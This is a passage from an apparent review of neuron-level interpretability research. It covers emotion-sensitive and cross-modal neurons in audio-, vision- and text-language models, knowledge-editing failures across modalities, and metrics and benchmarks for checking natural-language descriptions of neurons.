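Much of the evidence on emotion comes from a group at Johns Hopkins University and Imperial College London. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) first studied speech alone. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 recordings from three collections of emotional speech and, for each model, kept the recordings it labelled correctly. They then computed each neuron's firing rate for each emotion, which is the share of positions where its gate term was above zero.

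They compared four ways of turning these rates into a ranking:

- frequency: the firing rate for the emotion in question
- entropy: how evenly the neuron's firing is distributed over the emotions, where a low value means that it fires mainly for one
- mean deviation: the distance between the rate for this emotion and the neuron's average rate
- margin: the gap between the neuron's highest rate and its second highest, which counts only towards the emotion with the highest rate

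Three invented neurons show how much the choice matters. The last four columns give their scores for "angry".

| Neuron | Angry | Happy | Sad | Neutral | Frequency | Entropy | Mean deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| R | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

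Neuron P is the one a researcher would want, but only mean deviation and margin rank it first. The top neuron by frequency is Q, which fires on nearly everything, and the top neuron by entropy is R, which hardly ever fires.

The experiments followed a similar procedure. Zhao and colleagues deactivated the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion and measured how many percentage points accuracy changed on recordings of that emotion and of the others.

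| Model | Margin: same emotion | Margin: other emotions | Frequency: same emotion | Frequency: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.5 | +1.8 | −7.6 | −7.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −34.6 | −35.3 |

Mean deviation did about as well as margin, entropy did badly, and random sets changed accuracy by about half a point at most. The frequency result for Audio Flamingo 3 looks like the general collapse that Lu and colleagues caused in LLaVA-1.5 by removing its most active neurons.

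In Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.5% of the backbone is 2,652 neurons per emotion, so these are again findings about large groups.

Amplifying the margin-selected neurons raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points and lowered it slightly on the others. The same pattern would appear if the model simply answered, for example, "angry" more often, so it doesn't show that the model got better at recognising anger. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons without using the correct label, for example by boosting every emotion's set at once, the average gain was about one point at best, and Kimi-Audio got slightly worse. Amplifying these neurons can steer the model towards a chosen emotion, but so far it does little to improve overall accuracy.

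Neurons selected on one collection of recordings mostly affected recognition of the same emotions in another. The transfer was uneven and weakest for neutral speech. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise neutral speech by the lack of evidence for anything else, in which case there may be no set of "neutral" neurons that works across collections.

### From voices to faces

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the margin method to photos as well. They tested Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni on five emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. For each emotion, they selected 0.5% of each model's neurons using faces and another 0.5% using voices, then deactivated each set during both the face and voice tasks. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the matching emotion, followed by the average change on the others.

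| Model | Faces, face neurons off | Faces, voice neurons off | Voices, voice neurons off | Voices, face neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 / +2.5 | −18.1 / +0.9 | −14.9 / +1.4 | −8.5 / +0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 / +0.8 | −5.3 / −0.3 | −5.3 / +1.7 | −4.1 / +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −10.4 / +0.3 | −7.2 / −0.7 | −11.7 / +1.7 | −7.3 / +1.1 |

Neurons from the other modality had 50% to nearly 80% as much effect on accuracy as the task's own neurons. Random sets of the same number of neurons changed accuracy by about a point or less. Amplification also worked across modalities. Raising the activations of Gemma's voice neurons by 50% improved its accuracy at matching faces by 6.9 points, compared with 16.5 points for the same increase in its face neurons.

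The two sets nevertheless had few neurons in common. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They describe the overlaps as small, though larger for matching emotions than for mismatched ones, where they were often near zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni, two random sets of this size would share about 13 neurons, an overlap of 0.0025, so even a small overlap can be well above chance.

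Sets with so few neurons in common can have such similar effects partly because each list includes only neurons ranked above a cutoff. A neuron that ranks 2,000th for angry voices and 5,000th for angry faces responds to both but appears only on the list for voices, and deactivating it still affects both tasks.

The other reason is less favourable to the idea of shared neurons. Suppose a neuron is equally active on every face and always adds 0.5 to the logit of "angry". Switching it off makes "angry" less likely for every photo, so some angry faces get the wrong label, while some sad faces that the model used to call angry get the right one. Accuracy falls on the matching emotion and rises slightly on the others, which is the usual pattern in the table, even though this neuron doesn't respond to facial emotion. Transfer shows that the voice neurons influence the answer about a face, but not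 whether they respond to the emotion in it. That depends on their activations, for which the evidence is the small overlap.

The location of the neurons raises a similar doubt. Both sets were more common in middle and later layers, where a model may already be selecting an answer. A neuron that represents "the answer is anger" would be active for both faces and voices even if the model had processed them separately until then. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and had the models reply with a letter, so the neurons can't simply be promoting the word "angry" or a particular letter. The neurons could still represent the chosen category, and the researchers accept that those in late layers may combine perception with decision.

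The speech results also rest on weak performance. The three models recognised only 27% to 37% of the emotions in the recordings, averaged over the five classes, when guessing would give 20%. On faces they managed 49% to 64%. The neurons come from correctly answered examples, but many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If a model chose evenly among the five emotions whenever it didn't know, about two-thirds of MiniCPM's correct answers on speech would be guesses, and somewhat over 40% of the other two models'. Real models don't guess evenly, so these figures are rough. Activations recorded during guesses reveal little about how a model recognises emotion, and including them would make the voice lists in particular less reliable.

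### From voices to words

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that respond both to a recording and to a written description of it. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on four tasks: recognising emotions, animal sounds, the speaker's gender and the spoken language. They ran recordings and sentences through each model separately. For "angry", they used a set of angry voices and five sentences such as "This is an angry voice."

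They scored each neuron by its distinctiveness, which is its average activation for one label minus its average for the other labels:

distinctiveness(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over all other labels c′

Here μ(c) is the neuron's mean activation on inputs with label *c*, computed separately for audio and text. Suppose a neuron's mean is 2.0 on angry voices and 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 on happy, sad, fearful and disgusted voices. The last four average 0.5, so the neuron's distinctiveness for "angry" is 1.5. A neuron with an activation of 50 on every input scores 0. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' firing rate, this score uses both the activation's size and its sign.

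For each label, the researchers took the 100 or 200 most distinctive neurons in audio and the same number in text. They called neurons that appeared on both lists cross-modal concept neurons. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the lists for matching labels, such as angry voices and "angry" sentences, and then for mismatched ones, such as angry voices and "happy" sentences.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
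|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 0.245 / 0.093 | 0.094 / 0.075 | 0.264 / 0.100 |
| Emotion | 0.174 / 0.113 | 0.121 / 0.074 | 0.202 / 0.115 |
| Speaker gender | 0.144 / 0.070 | 0.127 / 0.046 | 0.098 / 0.072 |
| Spoken language | 0.177 / 0.089 | 0.125 / 0.087 | 0.216 / 0.090 |

Chance would give about 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the lists share far more neurons than unrelated lists would. Matching labels also shared significantly more than mismatched ones in all nine cases that the researchers could test. (Gender has only two labels, too few for the test.)

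For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, though, the two top-100 lists shared about 30 neurons when the labels matched and about 20 when they didn't, so most of the overlap isn't specific to the emotion. One likely reason is that the score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. A neuron whose activation varies widely can reach the top 100 for "angry" in audio and for "happy" in text without representing either emotion.

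The neurons don't seem to depend on the particular word. When Lin and colleagues replaced emotion labels with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", the new sets of neurons overlapped with the original ones by about 0.52, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for mismatched labels. This comparison used longer lists, of 1,000 to 4,000 neurons. Deactivating the synonym-based sets impaired emotion recognition nearly as much as deactivating the original ones.

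### Why comparing whole vectors missed the overlap

Earlier researchers looked for shared representations by comparing whole vectors. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, for instance, relied on cosine similarity to support their 2025 proposal that multimodal models pass all kinds of input through a "semantic hub" anchored in text. Lin and colleagues found that this measure barely distinguishes matching labels from mismatched ones. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, whether the labels matched accounted for 0.9% of the variation in cosine similarity, but 25% of the variation in neuron overlap. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, it accounted for at most 9.7% of the variation in cosine similarity and between 9% and 92% of the variation in neuron overlap.

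The cause is a few neurons that are highly active on every input. Suppose a model has three neurons, with activations (50, 2, 0) for "angry" and (50, 0, 2) for "happy" in both audio and text. The cosine similarity is 1 for angry audio with angry text and 0.998 for angry audio with happy text. These values are close because the first neuron's activation of 50 dominates both comparisons. Subtracting the other label's activations, as the distinctiveness score does, gives (0, 2, −2) for "angry" and (0, −2, 2) for "happy", which point in opposite directions.

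The toy example also suggests that subtracting a baseline may matter more than choosing individual neurons. Lin and colleagues subtracted a baseline before comparing neurons but not before comparing whole vectors. Cosine similarity might do much better with a baseline subtracted from the vectors too. Their result is a good reason not to trust raw cosine similarity, but it is weaker evidence that only individual neurons can reveal the alignment.

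### Steering the answer about a voice with text

If audio and text use the same neurons, a change calculated from text alone should alter what a model recognises in a recording. To steer a sad recording towards "happy", Lin and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average activation on "sad" sentences from its average on "happy" sentences. While the model processed the recording, they added a multiple of this difference to the activation of each cross-modal "happy" neuron. They counted how often the model answered "happy" and compared the result with that of steering five random sets of neurons of the same size.

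The cross-modal neurons did significantly better than the random sets for 42 of 72 labels: 18 of 24 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 of 24 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Emotion was the strongest task, at 13 of 15 labels. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the cross-modal neurons also outranked random sets matched for the number of neurons in each layer, so their advantage isn't just because they are mostly in later layers.

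In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Omni was given a silent recording. It chose "happy" 20% of the time without steering and 100% of the time with it. But steering the best random set of neurons raised the rate to 45%. The answer is evidently easy to change when nothing in the recording contradicts it, so 45% is a fairer baseline than 20%. The random sets probably carried some information about happiness too, because the design implies that the researchers shifted each neuron by its own text-derived difference.

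Steering every position could also work simply because the neurons promote the answer at the point where the model gives it. The researchers therefore repeated the emotion test in Qwen2.5-Omni, changing activations only at the audio positions, from which information can reach the answer only through attention. The cross-modal neurons kept 54% to 82% of their lead over the random sets. With silent audio, they still reached 100% for "happy", while no random set exceeded 30%. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that text and audio share neurons before the model arrives at an answer.

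### What the models lose without the shared neurons

Deactivating neurons gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues switched off larger and larger sets of a task's cross-modal neurons and noted when accuracy fell by more than a tenth on that task and on the other three. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell that far on the task itself first. Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion neurons were a clear example.

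One of the ten results is less convincing than the others. In Audio Flamingo 3, gender recognition held up until the researchers had removed 74,073 neurons, about 14% of the backbone. When they resampled the test recordings, this result was selective in only 39% of resamples, while each of the other nine was selective in at least 90%.

Deactivating neurons only at the audio positions also weakened the effect. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the number of neurons that had to be deactivated rose from 1,618 to 12,804. The effect was still selective, because the other tasks were not similarly affected until 189,409 neurons were deactivated. But much of the original damage must have come from other positions, such as the question and the answer.

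The two failures were both in DeSTA2.5-Audio, on animal sounds and spoken language. This model is unusual because its backbone also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. A French transcript reveals the language even if the neurons that respond to the sound of French are switched off, and Lin and colleagues could identify the right language from 83% of the transcripts. The transcripts can't explain the failure on animal sounds, since 94% of those clips had an empty one. DeSTA2.5-Audio also has a different backbone, Llama 3.1, which its developers kept frozen while training the adapter. Either difference might explain the weaker results, but three models are too few to tell.

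### Neurons from the text-only model

A frozen backbone is useful for research because every neuron in it is a neuron of the original text-only model, with the same stored vectors. DeSTA2.5-Audio's overlap of 0.121 for emotion therefore means that Llama 3.1 already had neurons that distinguish written emotions, and that some of them also distinguish emotional voices once an adapter has converted the sound into model inputs. Schwettmann and colleagues found much the same for images in GPT-J, so a language model doesn't have to learn new neurons for a new modality.

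Continued training may still change the text model's neurons. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both started from the text model Qwen2.5-7B, but their developers then trained the backbone on audio and text together. Their overlaps for emotion were higher, at 0.174 and 0.202. Joint training may have brought the modalities closer together, although the different backbones confound the comparison. Scoring the same neurons on the same sentences in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni could test this. Until someone does, it would be risky to reuse a neuron description from a text model for the multimodal model built on it.

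### Facts that change for a photo but not for a name

Work on knowledge editing, which changes a small number of a model's weights to correct a fact without retraining the whole model, suggests less sharing. For example, if a developer updates the employer of a person shown in a photo, the model gives the new employer when asked about the photo and the person's name together, but may still give the old one when asked about the name alone. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "editing decoupling failure" in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*.

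To find the cause, they asked about the same facts in three ways: with text alone, with a photo and a question that didn't name the subject, and with both the photo and the name. For each, they ranked the backbone's neurons by direct score at the final position. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons depended almost entirely on whether the photo was present. The overlap between text alone and the unnamed photo was only 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000, while the overlap between the unnamed photo and the photo with the name was about 0.93.

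Fu and colleagues conclude that models store a fact in separate pathways for each modality. That may be too strong, because their score, unlike Lin and colleagues', has no baseline from other subjects. Any prompt with a photo may activate a standard group of neurons, whoever is in the photo, and that alone would make the two photo conditions look alike and the text condition look different. Comparing photos of two different people could test this. If the top neurons for those photos also overlapped by about 0.9, the ranking would mostly reflect the presence of a photo.

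The failed edits are harder to dismiss, because they concern the model's answers and don't depend on any ranking. Fu and colleagues report that an existing neuron-editing method worked well for paired questions but much less well for text alone. Their own method, DECODE, selects one set of neurons with the photo and another with the text, then edits each set separately. They report that this made answers more consistent in InstructBLIP, LLaVA and Qwen-VL. A provider correcting an error in a deployed model should therefore test the correction in every modality users can ask in.

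### Recognising an emotion and speaking with it

Some multimodal models can also produce speech, and the neurons that respond to an angry voice might help to generate one. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repeat neutral sentences in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They used the successful attempts to select neurons, then amplified those neurons on new sentences.

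In Qwen2.5-Omni, doubling the activations raised the share of outputs with the right emotion by 4.3 points according to one automatic judge (from 25.1%) and by 3.6 points according to another (from 11.9%). Twenty listeners preferred the steered version in 62% of comparisons and the unsteered version in 27%. But the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words relative to the length of the reference text, rose from 19% to 30%. Tripling the activations produced larger gains in emotion but raised the error rate to 204%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The effect on MiniCPM-o-4.5 was close to zero.

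The effective neurons were in the language-model backbone. Repeating the procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module had no clear effect. The model therefore seems to determine much of the emotion before it generates the sound, in the same part of the network that recognises emotion in recordings.

It is less clear whether the same neurons are involved in both recognition and generation. The generation neurons were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, while the first speech study found recognition neurons mainly in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, which suggests two different groups. But the study of faces and voices, which used the same model, selection method and collection of recordings as the first speech study, found few voice neurons in the early layers and more in a middle band. Since the layers can differ this much between two similar studies, they can't show whether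 the groups are the same. Directly comparing the two lists of neurons would be more informative.

### Overlap within a single modality

A small overlap between the neurons activated by faces and voices, or by voices and text, is evidence of a difference between modalities only if the overlap within a single modality is larger, so both need to be measured.

In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected emotion neurons separately for eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu, in four models. The overlap between two languages was mostly below 0.10 and never much above 0.16, even though every input was speech. They estimate that 41% to 70% of the variation in how the top neurons respond to emotion is specific to a language or a dataset. They can't separate the two because each language had only one dataset, and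 some datasets used actors while others used natural speech.

They also tried combining the languages. Requiring a neuron to score well in all eight usually gave the weakest results of the combined methods. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivating those neurons no longer hurt the matching emotion more than the others, so the neurons that appear on every list are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the emotion. Averaging the scores over the languages, with a small penalty for inconsistency, worked much better. When tested on four languages not used in the selection, neurons chosen by averaging had a more selective effect than those from any single language in all four models, though the difference was negligible in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

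The speech-generation study contains an even closer comparison, within speech alone. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons twice for the same task and emotions, once from outputs that an automatic judge had accepted and once from outputs that people had accepted. The average overlap between the two selections was 0.118, meaning that only about a fifth of the neurons were the same.

An overlap of 0.1 between two modalities therefore can't mean that the remaining neurons are specific to one modality. Much of the difference would probably appear even if researchers repeated the selection within one modality using other examples. A fairer measure would compare the overlap between voices and faces with the overlap between two separate samples of voices. Without that comparison, the transfer experiments are a better guide to how much the modalities share. They suggest that the modalities share a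 substantial amount for emotion, since neurons chosen from one modality had at least half the effect of neurons chosen from the other. The failed edits suggest that much less carries over for facts about particular people and things.

### One concept through images, audio and text

None of these studies follows a single concept through images, audio and text together. Zhao and colleagues compared faces with voices, Lin and colleagues compared voices with sentences, and Fu and colleagues compared photos with text.

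Overlaps between pairs of modalities don't establish that any neuron responds to the same emotion in all three. Suppose a model has 100 "angry" neurons each for voices, faces and text. The voice list might share 20 neurons with the face list and a different 20 with the text list, in which case no neuron would be on all three lists. Or the same 20 neurons might be on every list. Both cases fit the published overlaps, but only the second would justify describing a neuron as representing anger in general.

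Qwen2.5-Omni would be a natural choice for the missing experiment. It accepts all three kinds of input, and both Zhao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues have already tested it on anger, fear, happiness and sadness. Their lists of neurons aren't comparable, because one team ranked neurons by how often the gate was positive and took the top 2,652, while the other ranked them by average activation and took the top 100. Someone would have to score neurons for faces, voices and sentences with the same method and cutoff, then deactivate only the neurons that appear in all three lists.

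## How can a neuron explanation be checked?

Researchers who describe a neuron as responding to angry voices are making a prediction: it will be active on recordings of angry voices and inactive on other recordings. Anyone with access to the model can test both parts of the prediction by running new recordings through it. Many published tests cover only one part, though, and several popular scores can't tell an accurate description from one that is much too broad or too narrow. (Whether the model's answer depends on the neuron is a separate matter, which takes deactivation or steering to settle.)

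### Six animal pictures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one framework. In this framework, an activation vector lists the neuron's activation on every input in the probing dataset. A concept vector lists whether each input fits the description, as 1, 0 or a probability in between. A metric compares the two lists and returns a score. The concept vector can come from existing labels, crowd workers, another model, or a generator that produces inputs to match the description. Whatever the source, the researchers advise testing a description on inputs that were not used to write it.

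Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset is six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Three of the metrics are simple fractions:

- recall: of the pictures that activate the neuron, the share that fit the description
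- precision: of the pictures that fit the description, the share that activate the neuron
- IoU: of the pictures that do either, the share that do both

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

IoU gives a perfect score only to "pet". Recall also gives one to "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision also gives one to "dog" and "cat", because the neuron is active on every picture of a dog or a cat.

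Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction, so recall is the share of active inputs that show the concept. Some of the studies they compare use the opposite convention and call this share precision. Readers who know the terms from machine learning may also expect the opposite convention, in which the recall of a pet-detecting neuron would be the share of pets it detects.

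### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues test the metrics themselves by taking a concept vector that describes the neuron correctly and introducing errors. In the missing-labels test, they change a random half of its 1s to 0s, which makes the description too narrow, as "dog" is for the pets neuron. In the extra-labels test, they add 1s at random until there are twice as many, which makes the description too broad, as "animal" is. The score should fall in both cases.

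Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and the correct concept vector has 1s for exactly those ten.

| Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10 labels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half removed (5 labels) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |
| Doubled (20 labels) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.999 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two vectors agree, hardly changes because they still agree on thousands of images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Most of the metrics that failed did so because they work poorly for rare concepts. For a neuron that is active on half of all inputs, accuracy falls clearly in both tests.

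The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons whose activations match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if, in every test, its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons. For 11 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added | Passed |
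|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation on the strongest inputs plus random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| AUC, with the neuron as a detector of the concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
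| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every cutoff. F1, AUPRC, IoU, correlation and cosine similarity were the only metrics to pass. Two others were borderline, including the type of score MILAN uses to choose its descriptions, which passed with some settings and failed with others.

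The results were almost identical when the researchers replaced the randomly added labels, which may look artificial, with real broader categories. Many ordinary mistakes also make an explanation too narrow or too broad. For example, "doughnuts" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots, while "birds" is too broad for one that responds only to flying birds.

Passing is only a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passed, but its value changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, whereas correlation stays the same. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each metric ranked right labels above wrong ones, mostly on output neurons whose right label is known. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall scored 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, close to IoU's 0.81, perhaps because few of the wrong labels were narrower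 versions of the right one. This is a good reason to prefer correlation, but hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons.

### Why the strongest inputs mislead

Most crowdsourced evaluations show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Bau and colleagues did this with 15 images per neuron. The procedure measures only recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. If all 15 images show dogs running on grass, "dogs", "grass" and "outdoor scenes" would all score well, even if the neuron is inactive on most images of dogs and most images of grass. The procedure also doesn't test whether the description fits the inputs that activate the neuron more weakly.

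Adding a few random inputs to the strongest-activating ones does little to expose a bad description. Bills and colleagues scored each description of a GPT-2 XL neuron on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a bad description can get a perfect score this way. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, even though the description is wrong about one of the two years it names.

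Researchers use the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly mainly because this requires less labeling. Measuring recall requires labels only for the inputs that activate the neuron, while correlation and IoU require people to label the whole probing dataset for every new description.

### Crowd workers and all levels of activation

In a 2025 crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues found a way to estimate the correlation from a small sample. They used the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, as their probing dataset. Paying three workers per image to label the whole set for one description would have cost about $600. A small sample chosen at random wouldn't work either, because it might contain no images of a rare concept.

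They therefore made an image more likely to be sampled if it activated the neuron strongly and if SigLIP, the image-text model, scored it as a good match for the description. To correct the resulting bias, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For example, an image that was 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counts for a twentieth as much. This method, called importance sampling, reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

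Workers saw a description and 15 images at a time and selected the images that fitted. They were wrong about 13% of the time, which is serious for rare concepts because mistaken labels can outnumber correct ones. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine two workers' answers with a prior, an initial estimate of the probability that the image fits. If the prior is 1% and both workers say yes, the probability rises only to 31%:

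(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

If the prior is 50%, the same two answers give 98%, so the choice of prior can matter more than the workers' answers. The researchers calculated the results twice, once with a prior of 1% for every image and once with SigLIP's estimate as the prior.

Testing one description cost $0.72, using 90 images and two workers for each image. The study tested 1,000 descriptions for $720, covering five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without their sampling and Bayesian methods. The table gives the correlation averaged over the two classifiers.

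| Method | Same prior for every image | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.14 |

INVERT (2023) picks the dataset label that best separates the images that activate a neuron from the rest. The winning linear explanations used SigLIP to find their concepts, so a SigLIP prior could favour them. But they also came first, with CLIP-Dissect second, when every image had the same prior. The order of the top two therefore doesn't depend on SigLIP's estimates, although third place does.

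Longer descriptions would have scored better. In an automated version of the test, with SigLIP in place of the workers, the average correlation in one classifier rose from 0.18 for linear explanations built from one class label to 0.29 for those built from an average of 4.4. Longer descriptions are harder to read, though, and testing them costs more because workers have to label every concept.

The study covered only late layers. Crowd workers also can't judge concepts that need expertise. Testing whether a neuron responds to early signs of pneumonia, for example, would require radiologists, who would cost far more than $0.72 per description.

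### Testing a description on generated images

*CoSy*, a benchmark from 2024, avoids human labels by using an image generator. Its procedure has three steps:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produces images from the description.
2. The classifier processes these images and a control set of ordinary photos, and the researchers record the neuron's activations on both.
3. Two scores compare the activations. AUC is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control photo does, so 0.5 is chance. The mean activation difference is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation on the control photos.

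The benchmark passed a basic check on output neurons. In four classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated the neurons about as strongly as real photos of the same class, though slightly more on average.

Average AUC on hidden neurons in six classifiers ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT chooses its labels to maximise AUC, which may give it an advantage. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Some of its low scores may be caused by the generator, though the benchmark's developers argue that a description should be understandable anyway. Scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers.

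*CoSy* can't detect when a description is too narrow, and neither can Ji and colleagues' test on generated images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of *CoSy*'s scores fail the missing-labels test.

The weakness is hard to avoid with generated images. Some control photos will also show the concept, but the test counts them all as lacking it, so the concept vector is incomplete. A score that reacted strongly to missing labels would therefore penalise good descriptions too. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to measure precision, measuring recall on existing images, and combining the two as F1. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing neurons in image models, still uses *CoSy* with its original AUC score. The test may favour *LINE* because *LINE* also generates images of concepts while searching for a description.

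### Descriptions of text neurons that failed

The most thorough early test used a text model. Huang and colleagues (not the team behind MINER) randomly sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 under Bills and colleagues' method. They count about 1,700 neurons at that level, while Feldhus and Kopf report roughly 1,000. Both figures are less than 1% of the model's neurons.

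For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neuron was active on 64% of them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 classified only 50% of the active words as fitting the description. F1 averaged 0.56, and descriptions that belonged to other neurons scored zero, so the descriptions do contain information. But these were among the best-scoring descriptions, and their original scores barely correlated with F1 (−0.1). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

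Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions causally by swapping activations between prompts. On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons selected using their descriptions changed the output about as much as swapping those of random neurons.

Neuron explanations are hard to check partly because natural language is vague. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate at all on a question mark. Over 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to disprove. A person given such a description as a reason for a decision would also find it hard to disprove. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language or another formal notation instead. That would make descriptions easier to test, but most people affected by the decisions couldn't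 read them.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the original scores and F1 to the mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly, which fails the extra-labels test. Feldhus and Kopf report that newer evaluations combine checks of whether a description predicts activations, covers the right inputs, and predicts the neuron's effect on the output. Most automated scores still measure only correlation, they write, and they call for causal tests, tests on unusual inputs, and a standard benchmark.

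### One neuron, three datasets

A description can also fail when the dataset changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used "neuron" to mean a single number in the model's final running vector, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward block.

The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". The top sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

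The researchers studied 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also examined random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated neurons most strongly, 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, and 14% of randomly drawn sets. A readable pattern is therefore poor evidence that the neuron itself represents anything, since an arbitrary mixture produces one about as often.

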